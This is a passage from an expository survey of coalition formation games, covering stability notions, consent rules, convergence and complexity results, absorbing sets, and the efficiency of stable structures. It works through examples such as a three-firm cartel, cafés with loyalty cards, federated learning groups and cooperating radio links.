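| Individual | Gains | None loses | No say |
| Contractual Nash | Gains | No say | None loses |
| Contractually individual | Gains | None loses | None loses |

Suppose Ann is in a pair with Bob but would rather be with Carl, who is alone. Bob would miss her, and Carl doesn't want her. The current grouping is not Nash-stable, because Ann would leave Bob for Carl. It satisfies the other three notions, because each lets at least one of the men block her move. If Carl welcomes her, individual stability fails too, and the grouping is stable only under the notions that let Bob veto her departure.

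Each extra veto removes some moves and so can only add stable structures. Every Nash-stable structure therefore passes the other three tests, and every structure that passes any of them is contractually individually stable. Which test to use depends on the institution. Clubs commonly let members resign freely but choose whom to admit, which matches individual stability. Contractual stability better fits a business partnership that a partner can't leave without the others' approval.

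*Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning* (Hasan, 2026) gives the receiving group a veto because a newcomer's data changes the model that everyone in the group uses. In federated learning, participants train a machine-learning model together without pooling their raw data. Each trains on its own data, and a coordinator averages the results. If the participants form separate groups, each group trains its own model. When a newcomer's data is very different from the data of the existing members, the model may get worse for them.

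Hasan assigns each pair of participants i and j a value v_ij, which both of them receive when they are in the same group. A participant's payoff is the sum of his values with the other members. If newcomer i joins, each existing member j's payoff changes by v_ij, so the group accepts i only if none of these values is negative. Suppose a newcomer who is currently alone has a value of 5 with one member and −1 with another. He would gain 4 by joining, and the group's total payoff, including his, would rise by 8. But the second member would lose 1 and would therefore veto the move.

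Hasan tested the model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, with four participants in each of five instances. In the main setting, every instance had exactly one Nash-stable grouping, which was also the only individually stable one, so the veto did not change which grouping was stable. Harmful partners were common, however. In three of the five instances, total welfare was highest when all four participants trained alone.

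A veto also protects members only as well as they can predict a newcomer's effect. Hasan estimated whether the participants in each pair would help or hurt each other, then compared the estimates with a benchmark that used more repetitions. Training the coalitions and measuring the gain on validation data correctly predicted help or harm for 27 of 30 pairs. A method based on how well the participants' training updates align was right for only 18. All the errors were false positives, so members who relied on either method would have admitted some newcomers who made their model worse.

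None of these consent rules protects players outside the two coalitions involved. Hasan's groups don't affect one another, so outsiders there need no protection. But in the three-firm market, firm 3 loses when the pair in {12, 3} breaks up, and none of the four rules requires its consent.

### The three firms under different rules

We now vary the rules of the three-firm market one at a time. Each firm earns 12 in the cartel and 9 when all three are separate. If two firms are together, they earn 8 each and the third earns 16. Merging always needs the agreement of every firm involved, and a firm agrees only if it gains.

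| Rule for leaving | Any number of coalitions can merge | Only two coalitions can merge at a time |
|---|---|---|
| A split needs the agreement of all members | {123} | {123} and {1, 2, 3} |
| Any firm can leave, and the others stay together | None | {1, 2, 3} |
| Any firm can leave, and the others become singletons | {123} | {123} and {1, 2, 3} |

The top left cell is the original version, in which only the cartel is stable. If we keep unanimous splits but allow only pairwise merges, the three separate firms become stable as well. All three would prefer the cartel, but they can no longer form it in one step. Two of them would have to merge first, and each one's profit would fall from 9 to 8. Even if they did, the third firm would refuse to join, since its profit would fall from 16 to 12. The cartel is still stable for the same reason as before. The outcome therefore depends on where the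 firms start. If they start as a cartel, they remain one, but if they start separate or with only two merged, they end up separate.

If any firm can leave while the others stay together, as in the delta rule, and any number of coalitions can still merge, no structure is stable. A firm leaves the cartel to earn 16 instead of 12. The remaining pair then breaks up, because either member can earn 9 instead of 8 by leaving. The three separate firms then merge into a cartel again, which raises each firm's profit from 9 to 12.

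If we combine free exit with pairwise merges, the last of these steps is impossible. The cartel and the pairs still fall apart, but the separate firms can't get back together, so {1, 2, 3} is the only stable structure. It is also the only one of the five that is not Pareto efficient.

Individual moves lead to the same results as pairwise merges, because three separate firms can't form a cartel by moving one at a time. Only the structure of separate firms, {1, 2, 3}, is Nash-stable or individually stable. Giving the receiving coalition a veto doesn't make the cartel stable, because a firm that leaves to be alone joins no coalition that could refuse it. If the coalition it leaves has a veto, the cartel is stable too, as it is when splits must be unanimous.

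The bottom row of the table covers free exit when the remaining firms separate, as in the gamma rule. The stable structures are the same as when every split needs unanimous agreement. A firm is free to leave the cartel, but it stays because it would earn 9 instead of 12 if it left.

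## Does a stable structure always exist, and will players arrive at it?

Under one set of rules, the three-firm market had no stable structure. Bonifacio and colleagues give a simpler example of the same problem. Three players can pair up or stay alone, but they can't form the grand coalition. They rank the other four structures like this:

| Rank | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
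| 1 | {13, 2} | {12, 3} | {1, 23} |
| 2 | {12, 3} | {1, 23} | {13, 2} |
| 3 | {1, 23} | {13, 2} | {12, 3} |
| 4 | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |

Player 1 would rather be with player 3 than with player 2. Player 3 would rather be with player 2, and player 2 with player 1. So in every pair, one of the two can do better with the player who is alone:

- From {12, 3}, players 1 and 3 pair up, which gives {13, 2}.
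- From {13, 2}, players 2 and 3 pair up, which gives {1, 23}.
- From {1, 23}, players 1 and 2 pair up, which brings them back to {12, 3}.

The structure {1, 2, 3} isn't stable either, because any two players gain by pairing up. The cycle does not depend on externalities. The only one here is that a lone player is better off when the other two are together, and the same moves would occur if he didn't care whether they were.

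If nobody can refuse a newcomer, even two players may have no stable structure. Suppose Ann wants to be with Bob, who wants to be alone. When they are apart, Ann joins Bob, and when they are together, Bob leaves.

### A quantity that rises with every move

The players who move in the three-player cycle always gain, but their gains don't accumulate. Suppose a player gets 3 points for his first choice, 2 for his second, 1 for his third and 0 for his last. In {12, 3}, player 1 has 2 points, player 2 has 3 and player 3 has 1. When players 1 and 3 pair up, they each gain one point and player 2 loses two. The total stays at 6, and after three moves each player has gained one point twice and lost two points once.

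To rule out cycles, we need a number Φ(C) for each structure C that takes every player into account and satisfies Φ(C′) > Φ(C) whenever C′ dominates C. If such a number exists, each move raises Φ, so the players can never return to a structure they have left. There are finitely many structures, so the moves must end, and they can only end at a structure that no other dominates. A stable structure therefore exists, and players will reach one wherever they start and whichever moves they choose. With three players there are five structures, so they will reach a stable one in at most four moves.

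Conversely, if no sequence of moves returns to its starting point, we can define Φ(C) as minus the length of the longest sequence starting at C. Φ then rises with every move.

Some rules supply an obvious quantity:

- If players can only merge, the number of coalitions falls with every move, so n players can make at most n − 1 moves. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* (2014) uses a rule like this for radio links, with a limit on how many coalitions can merge at once.
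- If players can only split, the number of coalitions rises with every move, and the limit is again n − 1.
- If a move must raise total welfare, total welfare is itself the quantity, and any structure that maximizes it is stable.

The arguments for merging and splitting work for any payoffs, including those with externalities. But the resulting structure is stable only against the moves the rule allows. If the three firms can merge but not split, {12, 3} is stable even though firms 1 and 2 would both like to separate.

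When players can both merge and split coalitions, the number of coalitions can go up and down. Apt and Witzel prove that the merging and splitting still ends if the comparison between structures is transitive and adding uninvolved coalitions never changes the result. Majority voting violates the first condition, and the three-firm market violates the second.

In hedonic games, total welfare also rises with each move if a player can move only when he gains and nobody in the coalition he leaves or joins loses. A structure is contractually individually stable when no such move is possible, so a structure of this kind always exists.

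Total welfare can rise even when nobody needs permission to move. Suppose any two players value each other equally. Ann and Bob value each other at 2, and Ann and Carl at 3. If Ann leaves Bob for Carl, she gains 1, Bob loses 2 and Carl gains 3, so the total rises by 2. Every move that benefits the mover likewise raises the total by twice the mover's gain. Hedonic games with such values therefore always have a Nash-stable structure. Bullinger and colleagues show that this remains true with limits on group size, as long as some grouping fits the limits and nobody may leave a group that would then be too small. If players may leave such groups, even contractually individual stability can be impossible.

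The quantity that rises with every move can be something other than total welfare. Hoefer and colleagues study games in which each coalition has a quality that all its members care about equally. Suppose players 1 and 2 get 5 each from their pair, players 3 and 4 get 4 each from theirs, and players 1 and 3 could get 6 each together. If 1 and 3 pair up, 2 and 4 get nothing, and the total falls from 18 to 12. But the list of payoffs from highest to lowest changes from 5, 5, 4, 4 to 6, 6, 0, 0, which comes later in dictionary order because 6 is greater than 5 in the first position. Every move shifts the list later in this order, because a new coalition only breaks up coalitions whose members were getting less than its own members get now.

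Other proofs use more elaborate versions of this idea. *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012) ranks structures instead of assigning each a number, and shows that in some hedonic games every deviation leads to a higher-ranked structure. *Reaching Individually Stable Coalition Structures* (2022) tracks several linked quantities at once.

### Coalitions that everyone in them likes best

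A stable structure can exist even if some sequences of moves lead back to an earlier structure. The best-known condition that guarantees a stable structure in a hedonic game is the top-coalition property, which Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez introduced in 2001. It requires every set of players to contain a coalition whose members all like it at least as much as any other coalition they could form within that set.

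We can build a stable structure step by step if every group of players contains a coalition whose members can't do better in any other coalition from that group. We start with such a coalition from the set of all players. None of its members will join a deviation that needs them to gain. We set them aside, pick another such coalition from the remaining players, and continue until nobody is left. In the three-player cycle, the first step fails because each player's favourite partner prefers someone else.

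Bonifacio and colleagues extend the idea to games with externalities, where players rank whole structures. They start from a "top-partition collection", a set of k structures that every player ranks as their top k, though possibly in different orders. The collection is effective if, for any two structures A and B in it, A contains a coalition that is not in B and whose members all prefer A to B.

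Suppose two pairs of neighbours, players 1 and 2 and players 3 and 4, could each host a street party, but two parties on the same night would ruin both. Everyone's two favourite structures are {12, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 34}, in which only one pair hosts. The collection of these two structures is effective because each pair would rather host, so players 1 and 2 prefer the first structure and players 3 and 4 prefer the second.

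The theorem applies when no player is indifferent between structures that put him in different coalitions. In that case, the structures in an effective collection are exactly those in the core, where no group can gain even by forming several coalitions at once. In the example, players 1 and 2 would refuse to help turn {12, 3, 4} into {1, 2, 34}, and the others can't make the change without them because a coalition stays together unless someone leaves it. Any structure outside the collection is not in the core because all the players would agree to move to one inside it.

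Bonifacio and colleagues get stronger results when externalities only break ties, so that each player cares first about his own coalition and only then about how the others are grouped. An effective collection then guarantees that there is exactly one stable structure and that players can reach it from any starting structure. However, they also prove that in this setting an effective collection can contain only one structure. The condition is therefore demanding, because it amounts to everyone having the same favourite structure.

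Another of their theorems, which is more widely useful, shows that when externalities only break ties, the possible deviations are the same as if players ignored outsiders. Existence conditions for hedonic games, including the original top-coalition property, therefore also apply to these games.

### A stable structure may be out of reach

Adding the grand coalition to the three-player example shows the difference between existence and convergence. Bonifacio and colleagues consider the case where everyone ranks it second, and we can also suppose that everyone ranks it first.

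| The grand coalition is | Stable structures | What happens if two players start as a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Not available | None | They cycle forever |
| Everyone's second choice | {123} | They cycle forever |
| Everyone's first choice | {123} | They can form the grand coalition at any time, but may keep cycling |

When the grand coalition is everyone's second choice, it is stable because any pair that left would include someone who preferred to stay. But players who start in a pair never form the grand coalition. One of them always has his first choice and refuses to let the third player in, and then his partner leaves him.

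Even when the grand coalition is everyone's first choice, the three players can keep cycling through pairs if the next pair always forms before all three get together. This is very unlikely if moves are random. If the next pair and the grand coalition are equally likely to form at each step, the players need two moves on average to form the grand coalition. More generally, Hoefer and colleagues note that if every structure has a path to a stable one, a process that chooses at random among the available deviations will reach a stable structure with probability 1.

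*Stable decompositions of coalition formation games* (Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme, 2021) traces such cycles to rings of coalitions, in which everyone who belongs to two consecutive coalitions prefers the later one. The pairs 12, 13 and 23 form a ring in the three-player example. Some rings are harmless because a coalition outside the ring can break them, as the grand coalition does when it is everyone's first choice. The paper shows that a hedonic game with strict preferences and at least one stable structure has a path to stability from every starting point if and only if every ring can be broken this way.

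The stable marriage problem, in which each man and woman ranks possible partners, has no protected rings. Players can therefore always reach a stable matching, although some sequences of moves lead back to where they began. Reaching a stable matching is only guaranteed if jilted partners remain single. Bonifacio, Inarra and Neme report that Tamura studied a version in which the two jilted partners pair up with each other, and found an example with five stable matchings and a group of 16 unstable ones that players can never leave.

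Strong externalities can also prevent players from reaching a stable structure, even one they all like best. Suppose four players all rank {12, 34} first but rank every structure with just one of those pairs near the bottom. If they can form only one coalition at a time, nobody wants to form the first of these two pairs. Depending on their other preferences, they may cycle forever through structures in which the only pair is 13, then 23, then 24, then 14.

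### How long it takes, and how hard it is to tell

*Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) studies hedonic games in which each player values a coalition by adding up his values for its other members. Everyone starts alone, and both the coalition a player leaves and the one he joins can veto his move. This process always ends, but the number of moves can grow exponentially with the size of the game.

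A short sequence of moves to the same final structure always exists. Each coalition in that structure contains exactly one player who never moved. Every other player could have moved just once, from being alone directly into their final coalition, in the order of their last moves in the original sequence. If ten players end up in three coalitions, seven moves are enough. But working out this short sequence requires knowing where the long one ends. Zech and Bullinger can find a short sequence efficiently when few players like someone who is indifferent to them, and they leave the general case open.

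Hoefer and colleagues report that players in the marriage problem can always reach a stable matching in a polynomial number of moves, but can take exponentially long if they choose moves at random. They also prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether players can reach a particular stable matching from a given starting point. No known method solves an NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

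Deciding whether a stable structure exists can be just as hard. Bullinger and colleagues report that in games with additive values, this question is NP-complete for Nash stability, individual stability and contractual Nash stability. We can check a proposed structure quickly, since each player has only a few possible moves, but finding a stable one may be very slow. The core is harder still, because even checking one structure may involve considering a huge number of groups that might leave together.

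These results cover worst cases, and typical games can be easier. When the values are random, individually stable and contractually Nash-stable structures exist and are easy to find, according to work that Bullinger and colleagues cite. Nash-stable structures usually don't exist.

Zech and Bullinger show that, given a game and a starting structure, it is NP-hard to decide whether the players can reach a stable structure. Deciding whether they must reach one is coNP-hard, so deciding whether they could cycle is NP-hard. These results hold for a wide range of consent rules, including ones where the members of each coalition vote on departures and arrivals. The exception is when both votes must be unanimous among those who aren't indifferent, because then the process always ends.

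The proof combines a game that cycles with a hard puzzle, which is to pick sets of three items so that every item appears exactly once. Some players act out attempts to solve the puzzle. If they succeed, they free other players to join the cycling coalitions and stop the cycle. A quick way to tell whether the game can settle down would therefore also be a quick way to tell whether the puzzle has a solution.

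### Forbidding players to go back

To ensure that the process stops, engineers often give each player a list of coalitions he has already been in and forbid him to return to them. He can belong to only 2^(n−1) different coalitions, so he must eventually run out of moves.

*Hedonic Coalition Formation for Distributed Task Allocation among Wireless Agents* (2010) uses such a list for mobile devices that collect data, and sets the value of any coalition on it to 0. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Distributed Coalition Formation in Energy-Aware Cloud Federations* (Guazzone, Anglano and Sereno, 2013) sets the value to minus infinity, for cloud providers that share machines to save energy. Both papers conclude that the final structure is Nash-stable, which is true only for the altered preferences, in which old coalitions have lost their value.

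Suppose Ann is with Bob, who doesn't care whether he has company. She leaves him for Carl, whom she likes better, and then Carl leaves her for Dana, whom Ann can't stand. Ann would now like to go back to Bob, but that coalition is on her list. Bob has no reason to approach her, so the process stops with Ann alone. By her real preferences, the resulting structure is not Nash-stable. Nor is it individually stable, since Bob wouldn't mind having her back.

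It also matters which coalitions go on the list. Guazzone and colleagues list only those that a player has chosen to leave, and this does not stop every cycle. If Ann keeps joining Bob and Bob keeps leaving to be alone, Ann never chooses to leave the pair and Bob never chooses to leave the coalition containing only himself, so neither player's list forbids the next move.

Their cloud providers don't need a list. Each provider receives its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the coalition over all the orders in which the members could join. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 1989 that we can give each coalition a number that falls by a member's Shapley value when that member leaves. If a provider moves to a coalition that pays it more, the sum of these numbers over the coalitions in the structure rises by the provider's gain. The process would therefore end at a structure that is Nash-stable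 by the providers' real preferences.

### What to predict when nothing is stable

If a game has no stable structure, we can still ask which structures the players will keep returning to. An absorbing set is a group of structures that players can't leave once they enter it. Within the set, they can get from any structure to any other. A stable structure is an absorbing set with one member.

Every game with finitely many structures has at least one absorbing set. If we start at any structure and keep moving to ones from which fewer others are reachable, we must eventually stop at a structure that players can get back to from anywhere they can go. That structure and all those reachable from it form an absorbing set.

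In the three-player example without the grand coalition, the three structures with a pair form the only absorbing set. If the grand coalition is added as everyone's second choice, it forms another absorbing set by itself. If it is everyone's first choice, it forms the only absorbing set. Sometimes the prediction is too broad to be useful. When the three-firm market cycles, the absorbing set contains all five possible structures.

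Absorbing sets can also be sensitive to small changes in preferences. Bonifacio and colleagues describe a five-player game with one stable structure and a separate cycle of five others. Swapping two neighbouring entries in one player's ranking makes one of the five structures in the cycle stable, so the cycle ends there.

If players can divide their coalition's earnings as they like, there are infinitely many outcomes, and the argument for absorbing sets no longer applies. Demuynck, Herings, Saulle and Seel proposed the myopic stable set in 2019 to cover such cases. Herings and Kóczy (2020), in *The Equivalence of the Minimal Dominant Set and the Myopic Stable Set*, give the definition for games without externalities. It is the smallest closed set of outcomes such that:

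- no deviation leads from inside the set to outside it, and
- from any outcome outside, a finite number of deviations can bring players as close to the set as we like.

When there are only finitely many outcomes, this is the union of all the absorbing sets.

Suppose any two of three players can earn 1 by working together, all three together also earn 1, and a lone player earns nothing. The core is empty, because giving each pair at least 1 would take a total of at least 1.5. The myopic stable set contains every outcome in which two players pair up and split the 1. The player left out can always tempt one of them away, so the pairs keep changing. But the three players never form the grand coalition, because a pair already has the whole 1 and adding the third player can't make all three better off.

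The second condition includes the phrase "as close as we like" because players may approach an outcome without ever reaching it. Suppose player 2 can earn 1 with player 1 or with player 3, and no other coalition earns anything. Players 1 and 3 keep undercutting each other by accepting a smaller share. Their share approaches zero, which is their payoff in the core, but never reaches it if every deviator has to gain.

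In these games, the myopic stable set always exists and is unique. It equals the core, defined to include outcomes in which players form several coalitions, whenever that core is non-empty. So if a stable outcome exists, players can always reach one or get arbitrarily close to one.

This is not true without side payments. In the three-player game, suppose each player gets 4 from his favourite pair, 3 from the grand coalition, 2 from his other pair and 1 alone. In {12, 3}, player 2 gets 4 and won't join a grand coalition that pays him 3. If the players can share their earnings freely, the grand coalition has 9 to divide. It can give 4.5 to player 2 and 2.25 to each of the others, which is more than any of them gets in {12, 3}. Herings and Kóczy report a conjecture by Kóczy that externalities can also break the link between the core and the outcomes players reach.

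## Are stable structures efficient when players look one move ahead?

Mochaourab and colleagues recommend deviation-proof structures to network engineers partly because they expect these structures to be efficient. They argue that the players' preferences determine which moves go ahead, and that this "accounts for efficiency in the outcome". They don't say whether they mean Pareto efficiency or high total welfare, and they offer no proof.

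Suppose players can only merge and split whole coalitions, and nobody's payoff depends on how outsiders group themselves. Everyone whose coalition changes then has a vote. Under the Pareto order, none of these players loses and at least one gains, while everyone else's payoff stays the same. Each move is therefore a Pareto improvement, and all the players end up at least as well off as they started. But a structure that improves on the starting point can still be worse than some other structure.

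With externalities, players can even end up worse off than they started, because some players whose payoffs change have no vote. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* notes that a merger in a radio network can help or harm the links outside it. Its voting rule ignores those links' preferences so that the merging coalitions can decide alone.

### When all the players can move together

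Every stable structure is Pareto efficient under a strong assumption about reachability, namely that all the players together can move from any structure to any other and do so whenever the move is a Pareto improvement.

To prove this, take a structure C that is not Pareto efficient. Then some structure C′ makes someone better off and no one worse off. All the players together can move from C to C′, and they prefer C′ under the Pareto order. So C′ dominates C, and C is not stable.

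The proof works with or without externalities, because there are no outsiders when everyone votes. It also works whatever moves smaller groups can make, since extra moves can only remove stable structures. But it depends on players accepting moves that leave them no better or worse off. Suppose Ann and Bob each get 1 when apart, but together Ann gets 2 and Bob still gets 1. If every deviator has to gain, Bob refuses and they stay apart, although being together is a Pareto improvement. Under that stricter rule, the proof only shows that no other structure makes everybody better off.

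The core that Bonifacio and colleagues use satisfies the assumption because all the players together can move to any structure under the Pareto order. Every structure in this core is therefore Pareto efficient.

An efficient structure need not be stable. In the three-player cycle, any two players can pair up, and each player's preferred partner prefers someone else. Every structure with a pair is some player's first choice, so any change would hurt that player. All three of these structures are therefore Pareto efficient, but none is stable, because the other two players can make a change without that player's consent. If only all the players together could move, the stable structures would be exactly the Pareto-efficient ones. Letting smaller groups move can make some or all of those structures unstable.

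### When total welfare decides

Similarly, in the games without externalities that Apt and Radzik study, when only the whole set of players can move, the stable partitions are exactly those with the highest total welfare. At least one always exists because there are finitely many partitions.

Stability is weaker when players can only merge and split. Apt and Radzik show that a partition is then stable if and only if it passes two checks:

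- No coalition is worth less than the pieces into which it could split.
- No set of coalitions is worth less in total than the single coalition they could form by merging.

A partition that passes the stability test has the highest total among all those that players can create from it by merging and splitting. It is only a local maximum, so a partition they can't create this way may have a higher total.

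In Apt and Radzik's four-player example, players 1 and 2 are worth 1 together, players 1 and 3 are worth 2 together, and every other coalition is worth 0. Everyone starts alone. If players 1 and 3 merge first, the total is 2, the highest possible. If players 1 and 2 merge first, the total is 1 and the process stops there. Splitting the pair or adding other players to it would bring the total back to 0, and merging players 3 and 4 would leave the total at 1. To reach 2, player 1 has to leave player 2 and join player 3. With only merges and splits allowed, this takes two moves, and the players reject the first because it lowers the total.

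Letting players move individually would raise the total here. If partners share equally, player 1 gets 0.5 with player 2 and 1 with player 3, so he would switch, and player 3 would welcome him. But player 2 would lose his 0.5, and he gets nothing in any structure that doesn't pair him with player 1. Without side payments, {12, 3, 4} is therefore Pareto efficient, even though its total is only half the highest possible.

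Individual moves are not always enough either. In another of Apt and Radzik's examples, players 1 and 2 are worth 3 together, and every other coalition is worth its number of members. The total is 4 in {13, 24} and 5 in {12, 34}. Starting from {13, 24}, no merge, split or transfer of one player raises the total, but swapping players 2 and 3 does. The players could also reach {12, 34} by splitting both pairs and regrouping, if they were willing to make moves that leave the total unchanged. But if 13 and 24 are worth 2.1 each, splitting either pair lowers the total, so without swaps the players are stuck at 4.2.

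Adding swaps to the rules fixes the smaller example, but stable structures can still be inefficient in larger games. Suppose players 1, 3 and 5 are worth 4 together, and every other coalition of the six players is again worth its number of members. The structure {12, 34, 56} has a total worth of 6. Raising it to 7 requires bringing together players 1, 3 and 5, who are in three different coalitions, and no swap between two coalitions can do that. Apt and Radzik suspect that only a rule allowing any change that raises total welfare would work in every game.

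### Efficient but impossible to stabilise

Under Apt and Radzik's strongest notion of stability, any set of players can leave and regroup in any way. A stable partition must therefore have the highest total welfare, because the set of all players can also regroup. But some games have no stable partition, such as their three-player example in which a coalition is worth 2 if it has one member, 5 if it has two and 6 if it has three.

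| Structure | Total welfare | A departure that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | Any two players form a pair worth 5 instead of 4 |
| {12, 3} | 5 + 2 = 7 | Players 2 and 3 form a pair worth 5 |
| {123} | 6 | The three split into a pair and a single player, worth 7 in total |

The other two structures with a pair work in the same way as {12, 3}. Players 2 and 3 can gain by leaving {12, 3}, although this test sometimes rejects a structure even when the departing players would lose by leaving. If players 1 and 2 share their 5 equally, players 2 and 3 have 2.5 and 2, or 4.5 in total, but they could earn 5 as a pair. Side payments between coalitions would not prevent every such deviation. To keep any pair from forming, every two players would need at least 5 between them, which requires at least 7.5 in total, and there is only 7.

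If the players can only merge and split, {12, 3} is stable. So in this game, the weaker notion leads to the highest total from every starting point, while the stronger one has no solution.

Merging and splitting is also certain to find the best partition if that partition passes a strict version of the strongest test. Merging groups within any one of its coalitions must always raise their total value, and any group that cuts across its coalitions must be worth less in total than the parts it has in each. Apt and Radzik apply this to shops that share transport by chain when sharing by city would be cheaper. Suppose there are two cities, each with one shop from each of two chains. Two shops in the same city save 4 by sharing, while two shops in different cities lose 1. Larger groups save less than they would if they divided by city. The chains start with a total of −2, split up to reach 0,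 and then regroup by city to reach 8. Every other possible sequence of moves also ends there.

Mochaourab and colleagues also mention that combining merges and splits can guarantee efficient outcomes, citing a tutorial by Bacci, Lasaulce and colleagues (2015), *Game Theory for Signal Processing in Networks*. According to the tutorial, the process is guaranteed to reach a Pareto-efficient structure if some structure is stable in the strongest sense under the Pareto order. By a theorem of Apt and Witzel, such a structure must be better than every other structure under the order in use, which for the Pareto order means that every player likes it at least as much as any alternative. The guarantee therefore covers only games in which the players share a favourite structure.

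### Why nearsighted players miss better structures

A stable structure can be inefficient because no single move leads to a better one. Bonifacio and colleagues give an example with six players who can form only certain pairs. The structure {14, 23, 56} is stable, although all six players prefer {12, 36, 45}. Reaching the preferred structure in one move would require all three new pairs to form at once, but under the paper's definition of stability, deviators must form a single coalition, and the partners they abandon end up alone. So if players 1 and 2 pair up, players 3 and 4 become single, and the result is {12, 3, 4, 56}.

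This game has three other stable structures, all of them Pareto efficient. If groups can form several coalitions in one move, the inefficient structure {14, 23, 56} is no longer stable, but neither are the other three, and the core is empty. The three separate firms that can merge only in pairs are stuck for the same reason as the six players.

The other cause of failure is that deviators ignore how their move affects everyone else. They can go ahead even if they gain less than the outsiders lose. Suppose four cafés on one street earn 5 each. Any two can launch a joint loyalty card, which earns each of them 1 more and costs each of the other cafés 3. No card can cover more than two cafés.

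| Structure | Café 1 | Café 2 | Café 3 | Café 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| {12, 3, 4} | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| {12, 34} | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

Cafés 1 and 2 launch a card because it gains them 2 in total, although it costs cafés 3 and 4 a total of 6. The result is still Pareto efficient, since cafés 1 and 2 can't both earn 6 under any other structure. With side payments, cafés 3 and 4 could have prevented the card by paying 2 each. The payoffs would then have been 7, 7, 3 and 3, which is better for everyone than 6, 6, 2 and 2.

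Without side payments, cafés 3 and 4 launch their own card, which raises their earnings from 2 to 3 and cuts those of cafés 1 and 2 from 6 to 3. All four would now be better off with no cards. But if players can change only one coalition at a time, the two-card structure {12, 34} is stable, because a pair that gives up its card while the other pair keeps one sees its earnings drop from 3 to 2. If all four could cancel both cards together, they would, but any two of them would then launch a card again, so no structure would be stable.

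In this example, the first card lowers total welfare, but the resulting structure is Pareto efficient. The cafés stay in a structure that is worse for all of them only if reachability is limited. More generally, if a stable structure is not Pareto efficient, then in some other structure at least one player gains and nobody loses, so a group that could make the move would have no reason to refuse. Ties are the exception. The players who would have to move may break even while only outsiders gain, or some of them may break even when the rules require every deviator to gain.

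Bacci and colleagues describe a similar conflict among seven monitoring stations that group together to detect a radio signal. Larger groups detect the signal more often but also raise more false alarms. The socially optimal grouping puts station 4 with stations 3 and 5, where its payoff is 0.9859. When the stations choose for themselves, station 4 joins stations 1, 2 and 6 instead, because this raises its payoff to 0.9957. If the optimal grouping is the one with the highest total payoff, the other six stations must together lose at least 0.0098.

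### How much welfare stability costs

Researchers often measure the loss with two ratios, which *Stable Outcomes in Modified Fractional Hedonic Games* (2018) defines for coalition structures. The price of anarchy is the highest possible total welfare divided by that of the worst stable structure. The price of stability uses the best stable structure instead. In the four-player game where merging can stop at a total of 1 or 2, the price of stability is 1, because the best partition is stable. The partition {14, 2, 3} is also stable, because no merge or split raises its total of 0, so the price of anarchy is infinite. Players who start alone never form that pair, since they would gain nothing from it. At worst they stop at 1, half the possible welfare. In the café example with one change at a time, every stable structure has two cards and a total of 12 wherever the cafés start, so both ratios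 are 20/12, or about 1.67.

A price of stability above 1 means that even the best stable structure has lower total welfare than the optimum. Hasan shows that this can happen with only three players. In his examples, the only Nash-stable structure puts all three together, but a different structure has the highest total welfare.

In *Cooperative Integer Programming Games*, Lee, Hildebrand and Büyüktahtakın (2026) study players who pool their budgets to pay for projects that none of them could afford alone. They call a structure stable if each coalition can divide its earnings so that no group inside it wants to break away. In one of their examples, a single player is worth 0, a pair is worth 10 and all three players are worth 12. For all three to stay together, every pair would have to receive at least 10, which requires a total of at least 15. The best stable structure is therefore a pair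 and a single player, with a total of 10, nearly 17% below the possible 12. If the three had been sharing the 12 equally, the pair would gain 2 by leaving and the third player would lose 4.

Even this figure holds only if players can split but not merge. With a pair and a single player, all three could gain by merging and sharing the extra 2. If players can merge as well as split, no structure is stable, so neither ratio is defined.

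The losses were much smaller in the games that Lee and colleagues generated by computer. They found both the best structure and the best stable one in 16 games with up to 16 players. Their totals differed in only one game, where the best stable structure had a total of 5,606 instead of 5,609, a loss of about 0.05%. Lee and colleagues used one game for each combination of size and pooling rule, so these results provide little evidence about how often larger losses occur.

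### What the radio simulation measured

The 17 radio links in Mochaourab and colleagues' simulation, each a transmitter and a receiver, all use the same frequencies. A transmitter with several antennas can shape its signal so that it cancels out at chosen receivers. Links in a coalition do this for one another, and links in different coalitions continue to interfere. A link's payoff is its data rate,

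log₂(1 + signal / (interference + noise)),

where the interference comes only from transmitters outside its coalition.

When a transmitter cooperates, it protects other receivers from its interference, which usually weakens the signal at its own receiver. Suppose the noise is 1, the interference is 9 and the signal is 30. The rate is log₂(1 + 30/10) = 2. If joining a coalition removes all the interference but halves the signal, the rate rises to log₂(1 + 15/1) = 4. If there were little interference to remove, joining could lower the rate. In the simulation, each transmitter had eight antennas, too few to protect the 16 other receivers, so a coalition of all 17 links would not work.

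In each of the 1,000 runs, the researchers placed the receivers at random within 200 metres of their transmitters. Merging combined with splitting gave the highest average rate, followed by merging alone and then individual moves. The links that cooperated most often were close together, where interference is strongest. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reachability, because the voting rules also differed. For a merge or split, every member of the coalitions involved had a vote. For an individual move, the link that moved had to gain and the members of the coalition it joined could not lose, but the members of the coalition it left had no vote.

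This ranking shows which rule gave higher rates in this network, but not whether any of the stable structures were efficient, because the researchers did not compare them with the best possible structure. Finding the best one by brute force would have meant checking about 83 billion structures in each of the 1,000 runs. Without that comparison, the best of the three rules could have come within 1% of the highest possible average rate or reached only half of it.

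An average also doesn't show whether an outcome is Pareto efficient. If two links have rates of 6 and 0 under one rule and 2 and 2 under another, the first rule has the higher average, but the second link is worse off under it. *Coalitional Games in MISO Interference Channels* reports a similar conflict in a network of eight links. The transmission scheme with the highest total rate gave link 1 a lower rate than it had when nobody cooperated, so link 1 would have refused to take part.

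That study plotted the highest possible average rate for the eight links. But it calculated this maximum with transmitters free to shape their signals in any way, while transmitters in coalitions had to follow a simple formula. The gap between the maximum and the coalitions' average rate therefore combines the effects of poor grouping and a cruder way of transmitting.

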